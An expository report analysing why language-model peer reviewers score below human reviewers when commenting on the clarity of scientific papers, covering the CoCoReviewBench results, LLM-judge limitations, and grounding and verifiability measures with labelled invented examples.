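# Why language-model reviewers lag behind human reviewers in judging the clarity of scientific papers

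## What reviewers judge when they judge clarity

In peer review, researchers read and criticise a paper before a conference or journal publishes it. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that around 2023 language models became able to take in a whole manuscript and write a credible review of it. Conferences have since begun trying them. In the second half of 2025, the organisers of AAAI-26, a large conference on artificial intelligence, gave each of 22,977 submissions one machine-written review alongside the human ones.

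Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, compared the review comments of many language models with those of human reviewers. The models came close to people on technical quality but lagged on clarity, meaning whether a paper is well written, organised and explained. The word "clarity" covers several qualities, and a paper can have some without the others, so the finding is hard to interpret unless each is considered separately.

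### How a conference reviews a paper

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the main venues for machine-learning research. Its review procedure, set out in a handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), is fairly typical. Authors submit an anonymous PDF with at most nine pages of main text. Each reviewer summarises the paper, then describes its strengths and weaknesses under four headings: quality (roughly, technical soundness), clarity, significance and originality. The reviewer also scores each of the four from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), the whole paper from 1 to 6, and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

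An area chair, the researcher in charge of a batch of papers, reads the reviews and writes an initial meta-review to tell the authors which objections could decide the outcome. After the authors reply, the reviewers and area chair discuss the paper, first with the authors and then without them. The area chair explains the decision in a final meta-review.

Reviewers therefore judge clarity in both their written comments and a numerical score. The two need not match, because a reviewer who notices a problem must still decide how much it should lower the score. For example, a reviewer may point out a missing definition and still give the paper a 3, because the gap was easy to fill or because everything else read well.

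When a reviewer complains that a paper is unclear, the authors may explain in their reply what the paper failed to explain. They may not upload a revised version, though, and the reviewer's recommendation must still be based on the original submission. A reviewer who understands the method only after reading the reply has therefore learned that the method may well be sound, but also that the paper did not explain it clearly.

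Unclear writing can also lower a reviewer's confidence score. At NeurIPS, the lowest confidence level applies both to reviewers who work in another area and to those who found the submission difficult to understand. The review form of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2023) combines the same two cases. A reviewer who got lost in a paper can blame either the paper or a gap in their own background, and an area chair who sees only the score cannot tell which it was.

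### AI reviewers and LLM judges

In this report, an AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a paper and writes a review of it. The simplest kind is a general-purpose model with a single prompt. Wu and colleagues also describe models trained further on human reviews, and systems that divide the work among several copies of a model. One such system, MARG, uses separate agents to criticise a paper's experiments, clarity and impact.

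For the AAAI-26 system, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 through five rounds of analysis on each paper. In the round on presentation, they asked the model to assess clarity, organisation and readability, and whether a researcher could easily follow the technical narrative. Further steps merged the findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper and revised it. The finished reviews commented on clarity but contained no scores.

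A person who uses a language model while reviewing is a different case, but recent reviews attributed to humans may contain some machine-written text. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the organisers assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned all use of language models and others to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey conducted afterwards, which found that 22.5% of respondents under the ban had used one anyway.

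An LLM judge reads reviews and scores them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical study of the practice, explains that the judge typically receives an item to evaluate, the criteria, and an optional reference for comparison. It returns a score or label, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions. Deng and colleagues used GPT-5-Mini to compare each AI reviewer's comments with human comments on the same paper and subject, and to give marks from 1 to 5. When a study reports that an AI reviewer did badly on clarity, a second model has often done the scoring, so the poor result could come from errors by either model.

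### The questions on the form

NeurIPS asks reviewers three questions about clarity. Is the submission clearly written? Is it well organised? Does it "adequately inform the reader"? NeurIPS also notes that a superbly written paper would let an expert reproduce the results. The entry in its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), which Deng and colleagues used as their definition of clarity, is nearly identical but adds a request for constructive suggestions where a paper falls short.

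A reviewer can partly answer the first two questions from the page alone, but the answer to the third depends on the reader. NeurIPS (2026) now makes this explicit in its guidance for different types of paper. Authors who apply machine learning to a field such as hydrology should write for a machine-learning audience, explain the field's jargon and assume no expertise in it. For theory papers, clarity includes readability and also conveying the intuition behind a definition or the overall strategy of a proof, so a proof can be complete and still be unclear.

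This report calls the third property explanation sufficiency: whether a paper tells its intended reader enough to follow and check it.

To sort individual comments, Deng and colleagues divided clarity into three parts:

- **Writing and organisation**, which also takes in the precision of terms and the presentation of algorithms, for instance in pseudocode.
- **Notation**: whether the mathematical symbols are consistent, defined and explained.
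- **Figures and tables**: whether they are legible, properly labelled and of help to the reader.

This scheme has no separate category for whether a paper explains enough. Some comments about this fall under notation and some under writing. But Deng and colleagues treat the details a reader needs to replicate the work, such as training settings and data splits, as part of quality, whereas NeurIPS mentions reproduction in its description of clarity. A comment that a paper leaves out a setting might therefore count as a clarity comment under the NeurIPS description and a quality comment under Deng and colleagues' scheme. Their choice is defensible, but it means that a low "clarity" score in the benchmark does not cover everything a reviewer might mean by calling a paper unclear.

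More confusingly, Deng and colleagues also give every review comment, whatever its subject, a mark for "Clarity", meaning how coherent, readable and well structured the comment itself is. Most of the models score higher than the human reviewers on that scale. The same set of results can therefore show AI reviewers ahead of humans at writing clear comments but behind them at judging the clarity of papers. From here on, "paper clarity" means the clarity of the paper under review, "review clarity" means the clarity of the review, and a "clarity comment" is a single point in a review that praises or criticises paper clarity.

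### Fluent, organised, sufficient

Reviewers in computational linguistics have long had to separate good English from good explanation, because many authors write in a second language. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the field's conferences, lists "The paper has language errors" among the objections that are often not real weaknesses, because scientific content should count for more if the writing is clear enough. Under ACL's reviewing policy (ACL, 2023), a paper does have a real weakness if it gives too little detail to understand what the authors did, or leaves the research question unclear.

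Actual reviews draw the same distinction. In the review collection *review evaluation test batch 2*, a reviewer for ACL 2017 complains that important details of the proposed models "are left out or poorly described", but says in the next sentence that the paper "generally reads fairly well".

The passage below is an invention and stands for the method section of an imaginary paper. Later sections return to it.

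> Noisy labels limit the accuracy of modern classifiers, and our method removes them before training. Five annotators label each example, and we score their agreement as s = a^τ, where a is the share of annotators who chose the most common label. A high score indicates that this label is probably correct. We use the scores to select a clean subset of the data and train the classifier on it. The exponent τ controls how sharply the score falls as annotators disagree, and we set it to 2 in all experiments.

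Three sections later, among remarks on the results, the imaginary authors add: "We assume that annotators make their mistakes independently."

The English is fine, and someone reading quickly will feel informed. The smallest fault is that τ appears in the second sentence but isn't defined until the last, so the reader has to glance back up the page.

The missing step is more serious. The authors never state how they use the scores to choose the subset. They may keep the half of the data with the highest scores, in which case τ has no effect, because raising every a to the same positive power leaves the ranking unchanged. Or they may keep each example with probability s. Then an example on which three of the five annotators agree survives 60% of the time if τ is 1 and 36% of the time if τ is 2, so τ affects the makeup of the whole dataset. A reader who wants to repeat the work has to guess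 which method they used, and the two methods give different training sets.

The third sentence, about high scores and correct labels, depends on the assumption that is stated late. Suppose five annotators choose between two labels, and each errs on one example in five. If their errors are independent, a unanimous label is wrong only about once in a thousand times. If four annotators copy the first, every label is unanimous and one in five is wrong. The authors state the assumption in the wrong place, which is a fault of organisation. They never state the selection rule, so reordering the paper would not supply it.

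Now the same method in poor English:

> Each example have label from five annotator. We assume annotators make mistake independent. Let a be share of annotators which choose most common label, and τ = 2 is exponent, bigger τ punish disagreement more. Score is s = a^τ. We keep example with probability s and train classifier on kept examples.

Almost every sentence in the unpolished version needs copy-editing, but a reader could write the program from it, which they couldn't do from the polished version. The unpolished version is also better ordered, because it gives the assumption and the exponent before anything that depends on them.

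Organisation can also fail on its own. If the selection rule were in an appendix of the polished version, the paper would still be fluent and complete, but many readers would miss the rule. ACL Rolling Review does not require reviewers to read supplementary material. It considers a request to move something into the main text reasonable but not a serious weakness, since the repair is usually simple. The opposite problem is also familiar, in papers where every section is where readers expect it but none has quite enough content.

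### Two comments on the passage

A reviewer might respond to the polished passage like this:

> The description of the method is sometimes unclear, and the presentation could be improved. The authors could explain their approach in more detail.

Or like this:

> Section 3 is missing the rule for selecting the training subset from the scores. τ has no effect if you keep a fixed share of top-scoring examples, but it changes the data if you sample with probability s. Could you add the rule, define τ where it first appears, and move the independence assumption next to the claim that a high score indicates a correct label, since that claim depends on it?

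Both comments are right that the passage is unclear. The first would apply equally well to thousands of other papers, and it politely encourages the authors without telling them what to change. The second follows the advice of ACL Rolling Review, which tells reviewers to replace "X is not clear" with "Y and Z are missing from the description of X". It identifies the unclear place and gives reasons that the authors can check, qualities that Deng and colleagues score as grounding and verifiability.

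The vague comment is also grammatical, courteous and easy to read, so it has decent review clarity. A tired human reviewer might instead have typed "sec 3: scores -> subset how?? if top half then tau does nothing". That comment scores poorly as writing, but it contains the feedback these authors most need.

Deng and colleagues found that clarity is among the harder subjects for an AI reviewer. This is surprising because language models write fluent, orderly prose on request, and a person who can write a clear method section can usually tell when someone else has failed to. One would therefore expect a model to find judging clarity much easier than checking a proof or judging an experiment.

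## The benchmark finding on comments about clarity

Peer reviews have no answer key, so researchers usually score an AI reviewer by comparing its review with human reviews of the same paper. Many have done this by counting shared words, but on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping word sequences, the open model Llama-3.3-70B scores about six points higher than GPT-5.2, a far stronger system. Deng and colleagues wanted to compare what the comments say, which meant accounting for two weaknesses in human reviews. Human reviewers mention only part of what there is to say about a paper, so an AI comment without a human counterpart may still be right. They also make mistakes, and an AI reviewer shouldn't get credit for repeating them.

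### Building the reference reviews

CoCoReviewBench contains 3,900 papers, 300 from each year of NeurIPS from 2021 to 2024 and of ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) from 2017 to 2025. Every paper has at least three reviews, and the sample covers weak and strong papers about equally. The reviews, authors' replies and meta-reviews are public on the website OpenReview.

Deng and colleagues processed this material with three language models in sequence. GPT-5 split the reviews into single opinions (one strength, weakness or question each) and matched them to the authors' replies. GPT-5-Mini sorted the opinions into 23 subcategories under five headings: Quality, Clarity, Significance, Originality and Policy (which includes ethics, privacy and anonymity). Clarity has the three subcategories already described, for writing, notation and figures. DeepSeek-R1 then grouped opinions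 about the same specific point, even if they disagreed. If one reviewer found the pseudocode easy to follow and another found it confusing, both opinions went into the same group.

Unreliable opinions were then removed. Where reviewers contradicted each other or authors explicitly rejected a criticism, DeepSeek-R1 used the meta-review to determine who was right, and the opinions it judged wrong were discarded. The longest remaining opinion in each group became the reference. These steps reduced about 134,800 opinions to 108,600, mostly by merging duplicates.

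PhD students in machine learning checked the results for 50 papers. They confirmed 93% of the groupings and 81% of the decisions on disputes between reviewers, but only 67% of the decisions on disputes between reviewers and authors. For rejected papers, that last figure was 50%. Deng and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the students, who tended to side with the reviewer whenever the meta-review was negative overall, even when the rebuttal was sound. Their two examples are convincing but too few to show how often this happened.

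The filter probably works less well for clarity than for technical matters, because it depends on authors openly disagreeing with reviewers. Authors have a strong reason to object when they think a reviewer has misread a proof, but when a reviewer calls a section confusing, they can promise to rewrite it even if most readers would have found it clear. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken opinions pass the filter when the authors' reply is mild or missing.

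### Scoring a single comment

Two small models, both trained from Qwen3-8B, split and sort the AI reviews in the same way. GPT-5-Mini, the LLM judge, then gives five marks for each subcategory. A subcategory gets no score if either the human reviewers or the AI reviewer wrote nothing on it. An AI reviewer's marks therefore don't fall if it ignores notation, or rise if it spots a notation problem in a paper where no human mentioned notation.

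The following example is an illustration, and both the comments and the marks are invented. Take again the imaginary paper on noisy labels, whose authors never state how they use their agreement scores to choose a training set. Suppose that three human opinions on its writing survive the filter:

- The rule for getting from the scores to a training set is missing.
- The assumption of independent mistakes comes three sections too late.
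- The authors never define what they mean by a "clean" subset.

The AI reviewer's only comment on the writing is this:

> Section 3 does not explain how the authors get from the scores to the clean subset. This makes the method hard to follow.

The judge scores correctness by how well the comment's opinion agrees with the references. A 5 means full agreement, a 3 means mixed or unrelated, and a 1 means the opposite opinion. The AI comment matches the first human complaint and contradicts neither of the others, so it might get a 4. It covers only one of the three complaints, which suggests a 2 for thoroughness. Grounding would be 5, since the comment identifies the section and what is missing from it.

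The comment is weaker on verifiability, where it might earn only a 2, because its only supporting reason is that the method becomes hard to follow. If the AI reviewer had added that τ has no effect under one selection rule and changes the data under another, the authors could have checked the reasoning themselves, and the score would rise to 4 or 5. The comment deserves a 5 for review clarity because it is two short sentences and its point is easy to see.

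The judge receives the comments but not the paper. In its instructions, Deng and colleagues renamed correctness "alignment" and thoroughness "completeness" so that the model would compare the AI comment with the human ones and not rely on its own view of what is true. The 4 for correctness therefore shows only that the AI reviewer agreed with the human reviewers about the paper, since nobody checked whether Section 3 lacks the rule.

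The judge is also told to treat praise such as "the paper is well written", and plain requests for clarification, as containing no claim, and not to score them for verifiability. This affects clarity comments in particular, because reviewers often write about clarity in these two forms. "What is τ?" can be a useful comment on a paper's notation, but it would probably be left out of the verifiability average.

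### Scores across all subjects

To get a human baseline, Deng and colleagues picked one human review of each paper at random and scored it against the paper's other human reviews. They scored the AI reviews against those same reviews, using a third of the papers. The first column of the table below gives the human score. The other columns give the models' average difference from the human score for all 18 models, the four proprietary ones (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-Mini, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash), the other 14, and GPT-5.2 alone.

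| | Human score | All 18 models | Four proprietary | Other 14 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.55 | −0.09 | +0.22 | −0.19 | +0.36 |
| Thoroughness | 2.37 | +0.04 | +0.38 | −0.06 | +0.64 |
| Grounding | 3.75 | −0.04 | +0.77 | −0.27 | +0.92 |
| Verifiability | 2.38 | −0.19 | +0.45 | −0.37 | +0.78 |
| Review clarity | 4.15 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.15 | +0.32 |

The average over all 18 models depends on which models were included, and it describes hardly any of them. The four proprietary models score above the human reviewer on every dimension. The other 14, as a group, score below the human reviewer on every dimension except review clarity. Eight of the 18 have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the weakest model, SEA-E-7B, falls 1.62 points short of humans on grounding.

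Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. When Deng and colleagues rescored the human baseline and four of the models on all 3,900 papers, the human scores moved by as much as 0.07. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, went from just below the human score for correctness to just above it. Average gaps of 0.04 for thoroughness and grounding therefore don't count as differences. The lead in review clarity is more reliable because 14 of the 18 models have it.

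Deng and colleagues report that reasoning models have better grounding and verifiability, and the group averages support this. But the models in the two groups also differ in size and training. The benchmark's only comparison that isolates reasoning is Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised grounding by 0.08 and verifiability by 0.13, left correctness almost unchanged, and lowered review clarity by 0.18. Both versions scored below humans on all five dimensions, so reasoning alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's lead.

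Length may account for some of it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that a GPT model raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers. On ICLR papers, its reviews covered 52% of the concerns that people had raised, while a held-out human covered 27%. When the comparison accounted for length, coverage was about equal. CoCoReviewBench's thoroughness measure does not correct for length, so a reviewer who makes three times as many points will match more of the references by volume alone.

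### Scores by subject

Deng and colleagues also broke the scores down by the five headings. AI reviewers did best on Quality, where their comments came close to or slightly exceeded human comments in correctness and thoroughness. Their comments on Originality and Significance were more mixed but stayed near the human level. Their comments on Clarity and Policy were clearly less correct and less thorough than human ones, especially those on Policy.

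Deng and colleagues call clarity the most consistent weakness of AI reviewers. Their comments on it rank towards the bottom for correctness, grounding and verifiability, and the average over all the marks is particularly poor. Their policy judgments agree less well, but they explain their policy concerns at greater length than human reviewers, whose comments on policy tend to be brief and procedural. As a result, AI reviewers match or beat people on grounding, verifiability and readability when they comment on policy.

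Averaged over all subjects and models, AI reviewers score slightly below humans on correctness, above them on review clarity, about level on grounding, and lower on verifiability. The strongest models score far above humans on both grounding and verifiability. The weakness that stands out is in comments on one subject, paper clarity. The table above therefore contradicts a common summary of these results, that AI reviewers are good at correctness and poor at clarity, grounding and verifiability. The results are easy to misreport because "clarity" is the name of both a subject that comments address and a mark that comments receive.

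The size of the gap is unclear because Deng and colleagues chart the results by subject without printing the numbers, and describe them only for AI reviewers as a group. This matters most for the strongest models. GPT-5.2 leads human reviewers on correctness by 0.36 averaged over all subjects. The published results are compatible with a drop of 0.2 from that lead on paper clarity, which would make clarity a relative weakness but leave GPT-5.2 still agreeing with the references better than a human reviewer does, and with a drop of 0.5, which would put it behind human reviewers.

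The gap on clarity may also be large because people are especially good at commenting on it, just as they seem to be especially perfunctory about policy. An AI reviewer could then write equally good comments on every subject and still compare worst with people on clarity.

### Agreement as a measure of correctness

A comment unrelated to the references gets a 3, the midpoint of the judge's scale, while the average human score is 3.55. If none of the human reviewers of the noisy-labels paper had noticed the missing selection rule, the AI comment would be just as true, and probably the most useful comment on the writing, but its correctness mark would fall from 4 to about 3. If the only human remark on the writing had been that the method was easy to follow, the mark might be 1 or 2.

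The rule of skipping subjects that no human mentioned gives little protection here because it seldom applies. For 97% of the papers, at least one reviewer comments on the writing. But a long paper can have dozens of unclear passages, and reviewers will mention only a few.

Scoring by agreement with the references lowers the marks of both the AI reviewers and the held-out human reviewer, which is a point in the benchmark's favour. It creates a gap only if the AI reviewers differ more from the references than the second human does. They might differ more because they judge clarity badly, or because they find real problems that people tend not to notice. Human readers get stuck in similar places, such as at the first undefined term, but a model that has taken in the whole paper before commenting may not get stuck there. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

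Deng and colleagues measured how much lower a model's comments score when the human reviewers didn't cover the same subject. They split the comments in four models' reviews into those on subjects the human reviewers had covered and those on subjects they hadn't, keeping only papers where the two sets were of similar length. The judge scored both sets against the same references. Comments on uncovered subjects scored 0.27 lower on correctness and 0.35 lower on thoroughness, as one would expect, since these scores measure agreement. But they also scored 0.23 lower on grounding and 0.15 lower on review clarity, which aren't supposed to depend on the references.

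The comments on subjects the human reviewers hadn't covered may really have been vaguer. Or the judge may have scored a comment more strictly on everything else after finding no match. If so, the consistency of the clarity result would be less impressive than it looks, because a single disagreement with the human reviewers could lower the scores for correctness, grounding and verifiability together, and these would not be three separate pieces of evidence.

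Deng and colleagues also repeated the scoring using the opinions that the filter had rejected as wrong as references. The human reviewer's agreement dropped from 3.55 to 3.08, while GPT-5.2's dropped only from 3.89 to 3.80. They read this as a sign that AI reviewers may reproduce mistaken criticisms. That is possible, but the students judged only two-thirds of the filter's decisions on disputes with authors to be right, so some of the rejected opinions were probably sound. Part of the human drop also results from the filtering itself, which rejected some opinions precisely because another reviewer had contradicted them.

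One bias would favour the models. The reviews in the benchmark have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on them. For this reason, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had models review only recent papers in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, a study of where in a paper AI reviewers find fault. If GPT-5.2 has memorised some of what people wrote about a NeurIPS 2022 paper, its agreement with them is partly recall. This would make AI reviewers look better than they are, though not obviously more so on one subject than on another.

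A more direct approach is to ask experts whether each comment is true. Unlike an agreement score, it can credit a valid criticism that no other reviewer made. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals.

### Text without the page

The human reviewers saw formatted papers, while the AI reviewers received only the text. This difference is an obvious possible cause of the gap, since one of the three clarity subcategories is about figures. *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark that also supplies figures and tables, criticises earlier work on AI reviewers for neglecting them.

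*FMMD* (2026) describes an experiment on 4,088 pairs of figures and review comments from the open-review platform F1000Research. Models received a figure, its caption and some of the text around it, and had to write the reviewer's comment. Expanding the text from a sentence to a paragraph improved the results only marginally, which suggests that reviewers' comments about a figure come mostly from looking at it.

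The models couldn't see the figures, but Deng and colleagues removed human comments that required seeing one. The models also gave fewer than 0.05 opinions about figures per paper. Since the judge scores a subcategory only when both the human and model reviewers have commented on it, figures can have contributed very little to the gap, which must come mainly from comments on writing and notation.

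Missing images could still harm a model's comments on clarity. Software that extracts text from a PDF often damages formulas, so that s = a^τ may come out as "s = aτ", which looks like a product. An AI reviewer might then complain about notation that is clear on the page, or overlook a real inconsistency in the damaged text. Extraction can also scramble pseudocode, whose indentation carries meaning. Comments on the organisation of the prose should suffer much less. All the models in the benchmark worked from text, so it can't show how much of the gap with human reviewers disappears when a model can see the page.

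Ghosh and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence. They had GPT-6-Astra review 100 submissions to ICLR 2027 in four ways, including from extracted text and from the full PDF. In every case, more than half of the weaknesses it identified drew on the appendix. The format therefore made little difference to this broad pattern, but the test did not measure the quality of the model's comments on clarity.

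### The model that gives the marks

GPT-5-Mini is both the judge and one of the 18 models under evaluation. Its reviews rank second, behind those of GPT-5.2, which is from the same developer. A model may well prefer text that resembles its own, so the size of the two models' lead over the others is uncertain. Deng and colleagues had human annotators check the references and the sorting of AI comments, but not the judge's marks.

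*Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily wording alone can sway a language-model judge. It compared 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS with 4,044 language-model rewrites that kept the judgments and arguments but changed the phrasing. In a sample of 50 pairs, annotators said 94% of the time that the original and the rewrite would give the authors equivalent feedback. GPT-5-Mini then scored the originals and rewrites on 29 measures of review quality from four earlier studies, excluding measures explicitly about style. The rewrites received significantly different scores from the originals on 23 of the 29.

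The CoCoReviewBench marks were not among the 29, but the size of the effect is still a concern. On one set of scales from 0 to 5, rewriting raised the scores for comprehensiveness, objectivity, fairness, actionability and constructiveness by about 0.3 to 0.4, more than any of the average gaps across the 18 models.

The wording of a review can evidently raise or lower its score, depending on the judge's instructions. AI reviewers write smoother prose than most people, but this doesn't necessarily inflate their marks. In another set of measures from Amirshahi and colleagues, the judge compares each review with a human one, which is closer to how CoCoReviewBench works. On those measures the rewrites scored lower, by 1.19 points out of 10 for analytical depth and 0.42 for technical accuracy.

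This is a more serious problem for the overall comparison with humans than for the comparison between subjects. An AI reviewer writes about experiments and exposition in much the same style, so a judge biased for or against that style should raise or lower the marks for both, which wouldn't make clarity stand out. Wording could explain the result only if AI and human reviewers differed in style in another way when discussing clarity. That is possible, since human reviewers often cover clarity in half a sentence of praise, but it requires an extra assumption.

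### Models of late 2026

The newest models in CoCoReviewBench, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini-3 family, are no longer the strongest available. GPT-5.2 scores much better than the small models on every dimension. The evidence on its successors concerns a different question, but it gives some reason to doubt that the problem with clarity will go away as models improve.

Ghosh and colleagues asked two OpenAI models (GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) to review 800 papers with long appendices from four conferences. They then traced each weakness the reviews raised to a section of the paper. For ICLR 2027, 62% of the weaknesses drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024. GPT-5, the older model in their comparison, stayed below 30%, so the use of appendices has grown as the models have improved.

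Human criticism clustered in the first five pages, where authors usually present their motivation, main idea and method. The models almost never criticised these pages and concentrated on the results and on technical details deep in the appendix. When people did criticise an appendix, they focused mainly on presentation and the core idea. Readers who get lost in a paper are likely to get lost where the idea is first explained. If the newer models find little to object to there, their comments on clarity could match human comments less often than GPT-5.2's did, however good they have become at checking statistics.

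That is a prediction, and Ghosh and colleagues did not score comments on clarity. Their main figure counts every weakness with any support in the appendix, but the share that came from the appendix alone was much smaller, at 14% for the models and 4% for people. The human and AI reviews also concerned different papers, and a language model did the tracing for both.

Repeating the CoCoReviewBench comparison with these models would require human reviews written without AI. The benchmark's most recent human reviews date from 2024. In the human reviews that Ghosh and colleagues sampled, the share of weaknesses that drew on the appendix rose from 6% that year to 28% in the 2026 review round. They suspect the increase came from reviewers' AI tools reading appendices more closely, rather than from the reviewers doing so themselves.

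## What makes a criticism of unclear writing specific and checkable

Authors who are told that their method is unclear need to know where the problem is (grounding) and why the reviewer thinks so (verifiability), whether or not another reviewer agrees. Deng and colleagues' definitions of both closely follow those of RevUtil, a collection of 1,430 critical comments from reviews at machine learning and language technology conferences. In *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) had three annotators score every comment.

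### Naming the place and giving the reason

Grounding combines two questions: whether the authors can tell which part of the paper a comment is about, and whether the comment says what is wrong there. The marks run from 1 to 5:

- **1:** The comment points to no part of the paper and is very unspecific.
- **2:** The authors can only guess at the part, and the comment doesn't say what is wrong.
- **3:** The authors can only guess at the part, but the comment does say what is wrong.
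- **4:** The part is obvious, but the problem is not.
- **5:** Both are obvious.

Saying where a problem is therefore counts for more than saying what is wrong. One of RevUtil's examples of a score of 3 is a request for more precise captions on "some figures", with every variable defined. The request is clear, but the authors have to work out which figures the reviewer means. Mentioning something that occurs only once in the paper is enough to locate a problem, even without a section number.

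Annotators score verifiability only for comments that make a claim, such as an opinion, a request for a change or a judgment about readability. The score ranges from 1 for a claim with no support to 5 for one supported thoroughly by reasoning, common knowledge in the field or references. As in CoCoReviewBench, requests for clarification and neutral remarks that something is absent get no score.

The comments below are invented and concern the imaginary paper on noisy labels. The marks are rough applications of the RevUtil scales.

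| Comment | Grounding | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption that annotators make mistakes independently appears only among the remarks on the results. It belongs in Section 3, because high agreement says little about a label if the annotators copy one another. | 5 | 5 |
| In Section 3, the definition of τ comes too late. | 5 | 1 |
| Several terms appear before their definitions. Readers can't judge a statement whose terms they don't know, so they have to go back and reread it. | 3 | 4 |
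| The paper is hard to follow. | 1 | 1 |

The authors could act on the comment about τ in a minute, even though it gives no reason. The comment about undefined terms gives a good reason, but they would have to search the whole paper to find the terms. Comments that give a reason but no location are probably rare, because the best evidence that a text is unclear is usually the unclear passage itself, and quoting it also shows where the problem is.

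Neither measure tests whether a comment is true. A reviewer who has misread a sentence can still point to that exact sentence and explain at length why it seems contradictory.

People also apply the scales inconsistently. Sadallah and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 for verifiability and 0.44 for grounding, the lowest of their four measures. They attribute disagreements about grounding mainly to implicit references. For example, if a reviewer writes that the authors tested a method on only two datasets, some annotators think the authors will know which part of the paper this concerns, and others don't.

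### Why unclear writing may be harder to pin down

A reviewer can point to an undefined symbol or a suspicious number in a table, but poor organisation often can't be pinned to one place. In the noisy-labels paper, the independence assumption and the claim that depends on it are both stated clearly, but they are too far apart. When an explanation is missing, a reviewer can only point to where it should be. The comment "hard to follow" describes one reader's experience, which the authors can't check by looking at the page.

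If this argument is right, clarity comments should score lower than technical ones on both measures. Among clarity comments, those about notation should score higher than those about organisation or missing explanations.

The first prediction fits Deng and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers' comments on technical quality largely match human ones in grounding and verifiability, while their comments on clarity fall behind. They suggest a similar explanation, that technical comments usually concern concrete issues with clearer evidence in the paper. But this is their interpretation of the results, and their charts of grounding and verifiability cover only the five main headings, so the charts don't show whether comments on notation do better than comments on writing.

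Two of the sample comments from RevUtil illustrate the second prediction, though they can't establish a pattern. A NeurIPS reviewer asked the authors to define a symbol on line 156 and to explain the colours of Figure 1 in its caption. That comment scored 5 for grounding and got no score for verifiability because it made no claim. An EMNLP reviewer complained that a paper gave too little detail on how the authors had filtered a dataset, and that comment scored 3 on both measures.

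The scoring may also undervalue clarity comments. Sadallah and colleagues had GPT-4o score the same comments and examined a sample of cases where its score differed from those of most annotators by more than two points. GPT-4o often gave low grounding marks to comments on the writing or formatting of a whole paper. The annotators had accepted these comments as grounded because the paper's authors could tell that the problem ran throughout. The sample contained only about ten disagreements on grounding, too few to show how common the error is. If GPT-5-Mini, the judge in CoCoReviewBench, makes the same error, it will mark down some usable clarity comments.

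The difficulty of the subject and the judge's error would also affect human comments, so neither can explain why AI reviewers lag behind people unless it affects AI comments more. This could happen if AI reviewers complain more often about the paper as a whole, or if people can more easily identify the unclear passage because they remember where they got lost. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Sadallah and colleagues tested these possibilities.

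### Reasoning models and other models

CoCoReviewBench gives each model's overall scores for grounding and verifiability. These scores cover comments on all subjects, so they measure how well a model supports its criticism in general. The table gives each model's difference from the human scores, which are 3.75 for grounding and 2.38 for verifiability.

| Model | Reasoning model | Grounding | Verifiability |
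|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | yes | +0.58 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | +0.43 | −0.15 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | yes | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | no | −0.30 | −0.59 |
| CycleReviewer-70B | no | −0.55 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | −0.63 | −0.78 |

All eight non-reasoning models in the benchmark score below people on both grounding and verifiability, by an average of about 0.6. The six open reasoning models average 0.24 above people on grounding and are about level with them on verifiability. Size doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, since Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, has more than twice as many parameters as QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, although the two also differ in age and training.

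General-purpose reasoning models seem to be better at identifying the part of a paper they are criticizing than at supporting the criticism. QwQ-32B scores 4.33 out of 5 for grounding but only 2.40 for verifiability. Human reviewers show the same imbalance. Even GPT-5.2 scores 3.16 for verifiability, which on the RevUtil scale means partial support with important elements missing. DeepReviewer-14B, a model trained specifically to review papers, outscores human reviewers by the same amount on both measures.

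An earlier comparison was less favourable to AI reviewers. Sadallah and colleagues took one human review and one GPT-4 review of each of 20 papers and scored the comments with a small model trained on RevUtil. The human comments scored significantly higher on grounding and verifiability. When the first author scored the comments by hand, the human ones still scored higher, but not significantly.

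The small model is a reasonable substitute for a human annotator, at least on grounding. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) uses the model to track the quality of reviews over time and reports an agreement of 0.53 between its scores and human scores, slightly above the agreement among RevUtil's own annotators.

### Counting references to the paper

A cruder measure of grounding is how often a review cites a numbered part of the paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, which compares human and AI reviews at ICLR 2026 and the journal Nature Communications, counts how often the ICLR reviews use "Figure", "Table", "Section" or "Equation" followed by a digit. The last column below is calculated from the average counts and review lengths.

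| Average per review | Figures | Tables | Sections | Equations | Words | References per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.8 | 34.5 | 42.0 | 6.7 | 3,447 | 33 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 2,579 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,893 | 0.2 |
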